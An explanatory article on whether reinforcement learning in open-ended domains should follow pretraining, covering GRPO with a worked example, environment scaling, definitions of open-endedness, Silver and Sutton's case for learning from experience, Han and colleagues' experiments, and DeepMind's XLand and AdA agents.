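# Reinforcement learning in open-ended domains as the step after pretraining: the case for and against

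## What is being claimed, and the terms it uses

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar products, get most of their abilities by learning to predict text that people have written. Developers then train them further by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and is adjusted so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In a 2026 newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain trace the current wave of this work to o1, a model that OpenAI trained on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. Laboratories have since added many other kinds of task, such as filling in spreadsheets and updating customer records.

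Many researchers hold that this further training must now extend to open-ended domains, roughly those where nobody can list the tasks in advance, such as software in daily use, simulated worlds and robots in people's homes. They argue that a system trained only on text will fail in situations unlike its training data, and that practice across a wide range of environments will teach it to generalise. The claim combines several questions about learning, money and measurement, and people who agree on one often disagree on another.

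### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Pretraining means training a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of mostly human-made text. At each position, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model. The text provides the right answer at every position, so nobody has to grade the predictions. But the model never acts, since its predictions don't change the text that follows.

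In reinforcement learning (RL) the model's own output decides what happens next. It takes one step after another until the task ends, and a program, a person or another model scores the result. One such run from start to finish is a rollout, and its score is the reward. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, trace the common methods back to a single objective,

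J(θ) = E[R(τ)],

where θ stands for the parameters, τ for a rollout and R(τ) for its reward. Training tries to raise J, the average reward over the rollouts that the current model produces. For a language model each action is one token, and the situation in which it acts is the prompt plus everything written so far.

There are too many possible rollouts to add up all their rewards, so the methods estimate the direction in which to change θ from a sample. That direction equals the average, over rollouts, of R(τ) times the gradient of log p(τ), where p(τ) is the probability of the rollout and the gradient is the change in parameters that raises log p(τ) fastest. The probability p(τ) is a product of factors for the model's choices and factors for the environment's responses. The environment's factors do not depend on θ, so they drop out of the gradient. The training program therefore has to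 run the environment and obtain a score, but it does not need equations for how the environment works, so the same update could in principle be used for a compiler, a website or a robot arm.

### One update, worked through

The best-documented method for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A reward is hard to use on its own, because a score of 1 means little on a task that the model always solves. The older standard method therefore trains a second network, often about as large as the model, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO drops that network and compares the rewards of several rollouts on the same task. The leading companies have not made public whether they use exactly this method. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an openly released refinement of GRPO, says that they conceal the details of their training.

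Suppose that the task is to repair a bug, and that the reward is 1 if the unit tests (small programs that check the code's behaviour) pass and 0 if they do not. The model produces 8 rollouts and 2 of them pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread, is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. Each rollout gets a weight, its "advantage", equal to its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

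- each of the 2 successes: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- each of the 6 failures: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's weight. The update makes the tokens of the two successful rollouts more probable and those of the six failed ones less probable, in proportion to their weights. The positive and negative weights cancel (2 × 1.73 against 6 × 0.58), so only how a rollout's score compares with the rest of the group matters. *DAPO* scores a failure as −1 instead of 0, which leaves the weights unchanged. Rarer outcomes get larger weights. A single success in eight would get +2.65, but if six rollouts succeeded, each success would get +0.58 and each of the two failures −1.73.

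GRPO also limits how far one round of updates can move the model. Once a token's probability has shifted by a set fraction, commonly 20%, in the direction that its weight favours, a further shift brings no gain. *DAPO* notes that a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before it meets this limit, so unusual choices become more likely only slowly, even when they work.

If all 8 rollouts pass, or all 8 fail, every reward equals the mean, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A model with a pass rate of 25% (the share of its rollouts on a task that succeed) fails all 8 about 10% of the time, and a model with a pass rate of 1% does so 92% of the time. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of rollouts needed to get at least one success and one failure as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the pass rate. The formula gives about 10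 rollouts at a pass rate of 10%, 100 at 1% and 1,000 at 0.1%, and no number is enough if the pass rate is zero.

*DAPO*'s remedy is to discard groups with identical rewards and keep sampling until the batch is full of groups whose rewards differ. As the last of several changes, this raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics competition from 42% to 50%. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), using groups of 8, found that it required more computation with no assured gain, so the benefit may depend on the set-up. Filtering only chooses among tasks, so it cannot produce a success on a task where the model has none.

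The mechanical reason for doing RL after pretraining is that RL builds on a model's occasional successes. A network with random parameters emits random tokens and will practically never repair a bug, but a base model sometimes will. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at firms that build training tasks for them, who put the lowest practical pass rate at 2 to 3%, or at one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. A model can still learn tasks that start at 0%. One interviewee described mixing them with tasks at 5% and 30%, so that by practicing on the easier ones the model learns to solve the hard ones. How far a model can improve this way depends on whether someone has supplied tasks of intermediate difficulty.

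GRPO also assigns credit crudely. If a successful rollout contains a mistake that the model later corrected, the tokens of that mistake get +1.73 like the rest. These errors in credit tend to average out over enough rollouts, but a long rollout has more of them and more steps to divide the credit among. Shen and colleagues list this problem and delayed feedback among the difficulties of training agents (models that act over many steps, using tools).

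### Environments, tasks, and getting more of them

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment as an executable set of rules. The rules fix which states are possible, which actions the agent may take, how an action changes the state, what the agent observes and what signal comes back. A task within an environment consists of a goal, any constraints, a starting state and a test of success. For the bug repair above, the environment is an operating system with a code repository and the tools to edit and run it, and the task is to make a failing test pass, starting from a given version of the code. A copy of a holiday-rental website is another environment, and one of its tasks is to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a given city for given dates.

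The industry uses the term "environment" more loosely. Barber and Denain report that some people use it for a single task in its own software container, while others use it for a whole collection of tasks. A developer's announcement that it trained on thousands of "environments" can therefore describe quite different purchases.

A developer can collect more rollouts on much the same tasks under the same rules. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Fara-7B, a small model for operating a computer. Agents act through a fixed interface, and checks on the outcome determine which of their recorded runs become training data. A developer can instead write more tasks under the same rules. TaskCraft does this for agents that use tools, combining simple goals into longer or broader ones without changing the tools. A developer can also build more sets of rules. EnvScaler writes programs that each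 define a new environment with its own tools and constraints on their use, averaging about 19 possible actions and 860 lines of code. In practice the categories overlap, since a new environment brings new tasks, and new tasks bring new rollouts.

Zhang and colleagues count two environments as the same if no way of probing them would give an agent a different statistical record of observations, actions and signals, however much their code differs. They class InfiniteWeb, a system that generates websites for training, as a source of tasks rather than of new environments, because making the paths needed for particular tasks work does not amount to building a reusable world with new rules.

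They argue that only variety in the rules trains an agent to cope when rules change. Their formal argument shows only that an agent's average performance in one environment can differ from its average across many, so improving one need not improve the other. It doesn't show whether an agent trained on a thousand sets of rules will manage a new one, which only experiment can settle. They also concede that where an agent will work under one stable set of rules, more tasks under those rules may bring most of the benefit. Their claim about variety therefore doesn't matter to a firm that wants an agent for a single accounting package.

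### When a domain is open-ended

"Open-ended" often means little more than "large and varied". A stricter definition comes from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a position paper from Google DeepMind. They consider a system that produces a sequence of things (designs, strategies, scientific papers) and an observer who tries to predict what comes next. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting the item produced at time T after seeing everything up to time t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

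- novelty: for any future item T there is a later one T′ that is harder to predict from the present, so that the expected value of ℓ(t, T′) exceeds that of ℓ(t, T);
- learnability: seeing more of the sequence always helps, so that for any t′ between t and T the expected value of ℓ(t′, T) is below that of ℓ(t, T).

A television showing random noise fails on novelty, because the observer has nothing more to learn after learning the statistics of the noise. Repeatedly switching it to arbitrary new channels makes it novel again, but it then fails on learnability, because seeing past channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

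The definition concerns systems and what they produce. To apply it to a domain, one can treat the domain's tasks as the sequence and the learner as the observer. A domain is then open-ended if nobody can list its tasks in advance and new ones that can be learned keep appearing.

Chess fails this test, though a chess program may pass the original one. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended for human experts because during training it kept finding strategies that surprised them and that they could learn from. They say the same of programs that learned chess by playing against themselves. An oracle who already knew perfect play would find nothing new in any of these programs. As a domain, chess has one goal, fixed rules and a finite number of positions. The novelty comes from an opponent that keeps improving, and learning from it produces skill at chess.

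Whether web browsing is open-ended depends on whether the agent uses the live web or a copy. The basic actions hardly change (clicking, typing, scrolling and reading), so Zhang and colleagues describe such settings as open in content under a fixed interface. On the live web, new sites and tasks keep appearing, and knowing one booking form helps with the next, so both conditions plausibly hold. But much training uses copies of websites. Barber and Denain say one copied application might support hundreds of tasks, and once the agent has mastered those, it has nothing more to learn from the copy.

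For a household robot, the physics stays the same, but nearly everything else varies, including the layout of the rooms, the objects, the people and what they want done. Drawers are similar enough that learning to open one helps with the next. A robot confined to a single tidy kitchen would run out of new things to learn fairly soon, so the open-endedness comes from working in one new home after another. A large number of tasks does not by itself make a domain open-ended. AdA, a DeepMind agent, trained in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, but Hughes and colleagues judge that the novelty of its behaviour began to level off after about a month of training because the tasks were not rich enough and its neural network was not large enough. A domain can therefore stop producing novel behaviour in a small learner before it would in a larger one.

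### The claim as five premises

With these terms in hand, the case for RL in open-ended domains comes down to five premises.

1. Human text cannot supply what is missing. Some abilities that matter stay out of reach of prediction, however much text there is and however large the model.
2. Acting in varied environments teaches skills that transfer, which is to say that they improve performance on tasks and environments outside the training set.
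3. The experience is affordable. Someone can pay for enough rollouts, counting the computing, the construction of environments and, for robots, the hours of real time.
4. Rewards can be found. For the tasks that matter there is a score that rises when the model does the task and does not rise when it merely appears to.
5. No further breakthrough is required. Present methods, with more environments and more computing power, will carry systems the whole way.

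If the first premise is true and human text falls short, something else is needed, but not necessarily RL. If the middle three are also true, RL would help and people can do it at the necessary scale, but it is sufficient only if the last is true too. Someone could think that RL in open-ended domains is needed but will not be enough, for instance because systems must also learn to retain what they pick up after training ends. Someone could also think that RL would be enough if it were affordable, but that it isn't needed because a cheaper route exists.

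"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" (Hughes et al.) argues that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, meaning that it can keep producing discoveries that are new and that people can learn from. Hughes and colleagues grant that a fixed dataset capable of producing such a system could exist, but they think it unlikely that anyone could collect it efficiently in advance. RL is only one of four overlapping routes they sketch, alongside self-improvement, automatic task generation and evolutionary search, so a reader could accept their whole argument and remain undecided about RL. They are hopeful but guarded about whether open-endedness is sufficient, suggesting that few steps may remain.

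The claim also comes in a moderate and a radical version. In the moderate version, RL follows pretraining and builds on it. Hughes and colleagues hold this view. They argue that models trained on human data provide the sense of what is interesting that earlier open-ended systems lacked, and that without it a search through all possible behaviour would rarely find anything useful to people. In the radical version, RL replaces pretraining. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect agents to learn "predominantly from experience", which fits either version, but both have since founded companies closer to the radical one. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on games, now runs Ineffable Intelligence. The company uses no pretraining and no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* by Sequoia Capital, which is an investor and so not a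 neutral source. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

The two versions disagree about whether human data merely helps a learner get started or also limits how good it can become. Proponents of the radical version can cite AlphaZero, which started from random play and reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without human games to copy. But self-play matches the difficulty to the learner automatically, which most domains do not. An opponent of equal strength wins about as often as it loses, so the learner's pass rate stays near the middle throughout training, where comparing rollouts is most informative. Tasks such as fixing a program or washing a pan do not adjust to the learner's ability. Without pretraining to provide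 the first successes, someone has to build a sequence of tasks that starts easy enough for an untrained network.

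## Why human text is said not to be enough

The best-known case for the first premise is an essay by Silver and Sutton, written as a chapter for a book on designing intelligence. They grant that imitating people has produced broadly capable systems that can write poetry, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents, but they doubt that imitation is enough at the upper end of ability. In mathematics, programming and science, they argue, developers have used, or will soon use, most of the data that could still improve a strong model. The number of words left matters less than it may seem, because the useful supply shrinks as models improve. A model learns little from text it already predicts well, such as a first-year textbook.

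Human text also cannot contain what nobody has found out yet, such as an unproved theorem or a material that no laboratory has made. Silver and Sutton conclude that progress needs a new source of data that improves as the agent does. A fixed program that generates exercises does not meet this condition, because a model that always solves the exercises learns nothing more from them. Acting in an environment can meet it, because a better agent reaches situations that a weaker one never does, as when a model fixes the first bug in a program and then discovers the second.

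### Streams of experience and planning

In the bug-repair example, a rollout ends when the tests run, and the next one starts from a clean copy of the code. Silver and Sutton want agents to work instead, as animals do, in one continuous stream of actions and observations that lasts for months or years. Such an agent would carry information forward and could pursue long-term goals. One of their examples is a tutor that follows a student's progress in a language for years. Suppose the tutor sets an exercise that the student fails on Monday but that raises the student's exam mark in June. Training that scores each lesson separately would make the tutor less likely to set that exercise again, while training over the whole stream could make it more likely to.

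Waiting until June for every lesson would be slow, and planning with a world model can partly avoid the delay. A world model is a learned model that predicts what an action will lead to. In another of their examples, a health assistant is choosing between recommending a local gym and recommending a podcast. The world model predicts how the user's heart rate and sleep would change after each recommendation, and how the conversation would go. The assistant compares the predictions, makes the more promising recommendation and observes what happens. It then uses any difference between the prediction and the result to correct the world model. The method works as long as the predictions are good enough to rank the options.

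Silver and Sutton also expect experience to change how agents reason. Current models reason in written human language, which Silver and Sutton think is highly unlikely to be the most efficient medium for computation. An agent that learned to think by trial and error might find a better one, though they admit that this could make systems harder to interpret.

Silver and Sutton use "experience" broadly in their essay. In a footnote, they define RL to include any adaptation by trial and error, even when a model reads an error message and changes its approach within the same session without changing its parameters. By that definition, agents that write code, run it and react to the result already learn partly from experience, and Silver and Sutton regard these agents as early signs of the transition.

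### AlphaProof

Silver and Sutton's main evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaProof writes proofs in a formal language, so a program can check that each step follows from the earlier ones. According to Silver and Sutton, it started with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, and its RL algorithm then generated about 100 million more by interacting with the proof checker.

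A system that trains on its own proofs, after a checker has accepted them, can keep producing new training data as it improves. It can prove harder statements, and the checker verifies those proofs as reliably as easier ones. Every accepted proof is correct, even if no human has written anything like it, so the system's errors do not build up in its training data as they could if the proofs were unchecked.

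AlphaProof shows that a system can learn from experience to go well beyond the human examples it was given, in a domain where answers can be checked exactly and with little compute. It does not show that the examples were unnecessary, since the system started with them. Most of the tasks in the essay can't be checked this way. For tutoring or health advice, Silver and Sutton propose rewards based on measured consequences, such as exam results, which raise other difficulties.

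### Whether prediction teaches reasoning

In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, a position paper from MIT and Harvard, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) accept that text contains enough but object to the way models learn from it. A model that predicts the next token can lower its error by using patterns other than the procedure that produced the text. A page of sums such as "3 × 4 = 12" gives answers without the working, so a model may memorise them. They think the model would have a better chance of learning to multiply if the page had "3 × 4 = 4 + (4 + 4) = 12". They believe that most text on the internet leaves out the working. As a symptom, they cite earlier work in which many models, asked to write Python with lists numbered from 1, still numbered them from 0 as Python normally does.

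But memorising has limits. There are about eight billion ways to add two five-digit numbers, while the rule for carrying fits in a few lines. With enough varied examples, a model of limited size can lower its error more by learning the rule than by memorising sums. Whether training finds such rules is an empirical question.

To test it, Han and colleagues asked models to solve simple tasks, which they solve easily in Python, in two obscure programming languages. Brainf\*\*k has eight commands, which operate on a tape of memory cells. In Befunge, the program lies on a grid and execution can move across it in any direction. The prompt contained the full rules and worked examples, ten of them for the printing tasks in the table. The table gives the percentage of correct programs.

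| Model | Brainf\*\*k: print two letters | Brainf\*\*k: copy five characters | Brainf\*\*k: sort five items | Befunge: print two letters | Befunge: Fibonacci numbers | Befunge: factorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 93 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 2 | 9 | 0 | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
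| o1 | 65 | 95 | 1 | 93 | 0 | 0 |

The copying task gives the clearest result. A correct program can be ten characters long, with the command to read a character and the command to write one repeated five times. The prompt explained both commands, but four of the six models never got it right. The sorting result is harder to interpret because many human programmers would struggle to write a sorting program in a language with only eight commands. A score of zero may reflect the difficulty of the task as much as a failure to transfer what the model knows.

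Han and colleagues attribute o1's lead in Brainf\*\*k to its RL training, which is plausible, though o1 may differ from the other models in other ways. It has no lead in Befunge. Because o1 is a pretrained model, its success supports adding RL to pretraining but is little evidence about replacing pretraining. All six models date from 2024, so their scores don't establish what models can do in late 2026.

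### Whether a human start holds a learner back

In a position paper, Han and colleagues suspect that pretraining leaves a model in a "local minimum", a state that small changes cannot improve even though a better one exists elsewhere. If so, later RL would refine human-like reasoning without finding anything better. Their precedent is AlphaZero, which became stronger than AlphaGo, an earlier program that had first learned from human games. But the two programs also differed in several other ways, including network design, so they ran a controlled comparison in Go on a small 9×9 board.

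One agent learned by RL alone. The others first imitated games by the top 100 players and then continued with RL, under a penalty for departing from that imitated play. Developers often use such a penalty with language models to keep them from producing nonsense that happens to score well. The agent trained by RL alone won every game against an agent that had only imitated. It won 66% of games against agents that had continued with RL under a mild penalty, and 92% when the penalty was five times stronger.

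Han and colleagues say that without the penalty for departing from human play, and with unlimited training, both kinds of agent could end up playing equally well. The handicap in this experiment therefore comes largely from the penalty, which a developer can relax. Han and colleagues add that RL on a language model without the penalty generally ends in gibberish. That is too pessimistic, at least for mathematics, because DAPO, the openly released method described earlier, leaves the penalty out and still improved its model's competition scores.

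They also tested a small language model, Qwen 1.5B, on picking out vectors at right angles to a given one. The pretrained model scored 89% on new problems, and RL alone raised this to 93%. When the researchers first trained the model on questions paired with bare answers and then applied RL, it scored 100% on the training problems but only 80% on new ones. It had learned to answer without intermediate steps, so RL had no steps to reinforce. This is useful evidence about one kind of imitation, but it cannot show that pretraining itself does harm, because every model in the test, including the best, began with ordinary pretraining on text.

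Without pretraining on language, a network would have trouble producing the first correct answers for reinforcement learning to reward. Han and colleagues put the vocabulary at about 40,000 tokens, so a network choosing at random would hit a particular five-token answer about once in 10²³ attempts. With a vocabulary of ten symbols, the chance would be one in 100,000. They therefore suggest starting with logic games that use few symbols, gradually enlarging the vocabulary, and then reusing the network's trained middle layers for language. The network would learn to look up facts in a separate memory, so that its reasoning did not depend on what it happened to know.

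Two observations from other work make it a little more plausible that skill at artificial games would carry over to language, though neither comes close to showing it. Developers commonly train models on code before ordinary text, and a network with random middle layers can learn modular arithmetic when only its input and output layers are trained. Han and colleagues concede that skills from badly chosen games might not transfer, that generating experience during pretraining may take too much computation, and that knowledge and reasoning may be hard to separate. For example, someone who pours very hot coffee into a porcelain cup rather than a metal one may be reasoning about heat or just remembering what people do.

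### Ineffable Intelligence

The largest bet on learning without human data is David Silver's company. Sequoia Capital describes the plan as an agent that learns endlessly from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". In Morningstar's *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission*, the company gives the intended range as elementary motor skills to profound intellectual breakthroughs. The plan goes further than the essay, in which Silver and Sutton wrote of combining AlphaZero's ability to discover things for itself with the breadth that human data had brought, and allowed a small amount of human data to guide a large amount of autonomous learning.

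The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. It was Europe's largest seed round (a first round of venture funding) so far. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government programme that invests in AI companies, invested alongside the British Business Bank and offers start-ups access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. In June the company chose Google Cloud to provide its computing on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

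Three of the six senior researchers and managers whose arrival Kahn reported in September had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar is an awkward precedent for the plan because it imitated recorded human games before it began RL. StarCraft also requires a far narrower range of skills than Ineffable Intelligence is aiming for. The company does not appear to have published any results by December 2026, so its funding is evidence that investors trust Silver's record, but not yet that the method works.

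Sutton's own position is also in tension with the idea of a purpose-built world. According to Sequoia Capital's summary of an interview with him and Khurram Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab, their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep correcting its approximations while it works. If that is right, an agent could learn everything it can from an artificial world and still be unprepared for the real one. Silver and Sutton observe that earlier RL systems mastered closed problems in simulators but did not progress to open-ended problems in reality.

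### Does imitation cap ability?

A model that perfectly predicted one amateur's chess moves would make that amateur's mistakes. But pretraining uses the writing of millions of people, who together can know more than any one of them. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. A model that had learned how often people give each answer, and always gave the more common one, would do as well as the majority and much better than a typical person. A model can also connect a fact from chemistry with one from medicine when no single reader had done so.

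Pooling what people know doesn't correct an error they all share, and this is where Silver and Sutton's historical argument is strongest. They suggest that a model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago would have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. Averaging the views of everyone alive then would not have produced quantum theory. People got past each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles, and Silver and Sutton believe that an AI must do the same or remain an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge.

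The history supports the need for new observations, but a system can draw conclusions from observations that others have made. Johannes Kepler worked out the shape of planetary orbits largely from Tycho Brahe's measurements. A model could likewise learn from the results that scientists keep publishing. It would then depend on how fast people run experiments and which ones they choose, which is a real limit but a looser one than being confined to what people already know.

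In mathematics, the consequences of known axioms follow without any new measurement, so a system can advance by searching for proofs and checking them. That makes mathematics the easiest place for a model that began with human text to go beyond it. Such an advance was claimed in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. El Español's *La Superinteligencia se acerca y este experto en IA avisa* (2026) reports that he published a four-page statement with a link to code meant to validate the result, and said that Claude had far outdone him near the end. The article treats the proof as unconfirmed and stresses the need for independent checking. Bauschard's commentary *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*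 (2026) reports that in the same week Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in the theory of computation, five hours apart.

If the Riemann proof holds up, it will be hard to argue that training first on human text limits a system to what people already know. The proof would count much more against the radical version of the claim than against the moderate one. Silver and Sutton say only that imitation "in isolation" is unlikely to reach superhuman ability across many important topics. Claude did not learn by imitation alone, because Anthropic also trains it with RL. Alpöge also worked with it for months, and the proof would not show how much each of these contributed.

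Human text also contains little about skills that people rarely put into words. When Elon Musk claimed that superintelligence had arrived, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a long-standing critic of language models, replied that cars still cannot drive themselves in all conditions, whereas most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reports the exchange. The comparison is uneven because the teenager has already spent 17 years seeing and moving. But that experience is also the strongest reason to think that text leaves something out, since nobody has written down most of what people learn in those years.

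### Has pretraining stalled?

Silver and Sutton describe progress from human data alone as "demonstrably slowing", but they give no measurements. If progress has slowed, each improvement costs more than the one before, but pretraining may still be worth paying for. Developers would have to find another method if progress had stalled and more text and larger models brought no improvement.

The programming test by Han and colleagues is a small illustration of how much the benefit of a larger model can depend on the task. Llama 3.1 70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B. With one worked example, the larger model printed two letters in Befunge 92% of the time, against 19% for the smaller. In Brainf\*\*k, even with ten examples, it succeeded only 10% of the time, against 7% for the smaller, while o1 reached 65%. The larger of the Qwen models did worse than the smaller in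 Befunge with one example, at 8% against 15%.

The scores of newer models cannot by themselves show whether human text is enough. Companies now release models trained with both pretraining and RL, so outsiders cannot tell which one produced a better score. Researchers with inside knowledge also disagree. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that Silver is one of a growing number of prominent researchers who doubt that current language models can reach superintelligence, and that some at DeepMind and many at Anthropic and OpenAI still expect these models to advance a long way.

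The claim that human text is not enough could hold even if progress from pretraining has not stalled. A slowdown would give developers a reason to move money from pretraining to RL if the next improvement costs less there. Even steady gains from pretraining would leave out whatever people have never discovered or written down, though they would undermine the more urgent claim that developers have no other way to improve their models.

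## What training across many simulated games has shown

RL's most famous successes gave little support to the second premise, that acting in varied environments teaches skills that transfer. AlphaZero had to train separately on chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, according to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021). The agents that mastered Atari video games, StarCraft II and Dota 2 also had to train separately on each game.

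Game-playing networks fail to transfer between board games partly because of their design. A network designed for chess takes in a chess position and outputs a chess move, so it cannot play Go. Atari is a fairer test because every game has the same kind of screen and joystick, but an agent that had become superhuman at one game still had to learn the next from scratch.

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* that some of these agents coped with maps and opponents they had never encountered. However, their goals stayed the same between training and testing, and changing the goal could make an agent fail completely. The agents seem to have coped with the kinds of change they had encountered in training, which is a reason to vary more things during training.

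### Why variety should produce general strategies

An agent that always plays the same game from the same starting position can get the best score by memorising a sequence of moves. RL only trains the agent to increase its average reward, which in this case doesn't require learning anything more general.

Suppose a room contains four objects, which make six possible pairs. Bringing one of these pairs together produces a prize. The agent gets six tries, and the room resets after each. If the same pair works in every room, an agent that memorises it earns six prizes per room. But suppose the working pair varies randomly between rooms and the agent can't tell in advance which one it is. An agent that always uses the same pair is right in one room out of six, so it averages one prize per room. An agent that tries each pair in turn until one works, then repeats it, averages 3.5. Training on many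 such rooms therefore favours experimenting and remembering, though nobody has programmed either.

Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning, or learning to learn. During training, the agent's parameters change slowly over many rooms. In a new room they stay fixed, and the agent adapts by using its memory of what it has just tried.

The argument depends on having too many rooms to memorise. If there were only fifty, and they all looked different, a large network could store the answer to each. An agent also has no reason to prepare for changes that never occur in training. In the example, the right pair of objects varies, but bringing the right pair together always works, so the agent would gain nothing from learning to throw or stack objects. How general its strategy becomes depends on the generator, the program that makes the tasks.

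### Automatic curricula

A generator that combines objects and goals at random makes mostly trivial or impossible tasks, and an agent learns nothing from these. To deal with this, an automatic curriculum chooses tasks based on the agent's current results and replaces them as the agent improves.

Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *Kinetix*, rank tasks by learnability, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's pass rate. The score is 0.25 for a task the agent solves half the time, 0.09 at a pass rate of 10%, about 0.01 at 1%, and zero for a task it always or never solves. The training program tests the agent on a large batch of random tasks, trains it on those with the highest scores for a fixed period, and then selects again.

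In XLand, a simulated world that DeepMind built in 2021, Stooke and colleagues filtered the agent's training tasks. Before training on a task, the agent attempted it ten times, and so did a player that chose its actions at random. The filter kept the task only if the random player did badly, the agent reliably did better, and the agent rarely got a high score. Without the filter, the agent's score on its weaker games fell by about 65%.

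A curriculum can only choose from the tasks its generator makes, and a selection method that works in one simulator may not help in another. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained AdA, the successor to the XLand agents, using an archive of 1,000 tasks on which the agent's predictions of its own reward were least accurate. This worked better than a filter like XLand's, and both worked much better than picking tasks at random. The tasks also grew harder as training went on, although the method did not explicitly select for difficulty. But when Matthews and colleagues tried the archive method in their own simulator, it did no better than random choice.

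### XLand

XLand consists of platforms, ramps and movable objects in three colours and four shapes. An agent sees this world in first person and shares it with one or two other players. A program generates the landscapes and also the goals, which combine simple relations such as holding, seeing or being near something. In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the other, and the other's is to stay out of sight. The agent gets a point for every time step at which its goal is met, up to 900 in a two-minute game.

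Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents, and each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one. DeepMind reports that each agent in the last generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 landscapes in the course of 200 billion steps. At the simulator's normal speed, those steps would take about 850 years.

The best agent was then tested on 11,746 new tasks without further training. It scored at least one point in 95% of them, and the rest were impossible even for a person. One point out of 900 is a low bar, so Stooke and colleagues also compared its scores with the best that a mixture of previously trained agents could achieve. It reached 112% of that benchmark on the median game and 82% at the 10th percentile, near the bottom of its range. These figures show that it was better than DeepMind's other agents across most games, but they do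 not compare it with a person.

Some of the 42 hand-written tasks differed more from the training tasks. In one, the agent had to reach a pyramid on a high platform with no ramp, a situation the generator never produced. The agent threw objects until a slab landed against the platform, froze the slab with a gadget and walked up it. DeepMind cautions that such behaviour often looks accidental, though it occurred consistently.

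The agent failed at other tasks. When a chasm lay between it and its target, it fell in and stayed there. The training landscapes had contained no inescapable pits, so it had never had a reason to avoid one. It also failed when it needed several ramps to climb several floors, and when it had to lead another player, which was programmed to follow it, onto a particular floor. That last task would have required it to experiment with the other player's behaviour.

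Half an hour of further training on each of a selection of the hand-written tasks raised the agent's average score from 39% to 77% of the 900-point maximum, and it learned to lead the follower to the right floor. Agents trained from scratch for the same half hour averaged 9%, and most scored zero. But these agents also had to learn to see, walk and pick things up, so the comparison can't separate general strategy from familiarity with XLand. A comparison with an agent that had spent its 200 billion steps on a handful of XLand games would have been more informative.

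### AdA

The physics of XLand never changed, but for AdA, DeepMind added rules about what objects turn into and varied them from task to task. For instance, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The generator links up to four such rules in a chain that leads to the goal, then adds spare objects and dead-end rules that use up something the agent needs. It also hides some of the rules, wholly or in part. An agent that tries everything can make the task unsolvable, so it has to experiment with some care. Each try lasts 10 to 40 seconds, after which the task resets and the agent keeps its memory.

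AdA trained for 100 billion steps, with one to six tries at each task. Bauer and colleagues then fixed its parameters and gave it 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. Its score improved with more tries on more than 80% of them. In one hand-written task, the goal is to hold a black cube that does not exist at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube and another destroys the ingredients. AdA tried different combinations until it found the right one, then repeated it faster. With eight tries, it scored nearly as well as a copy that had received extra training on the test tasks.

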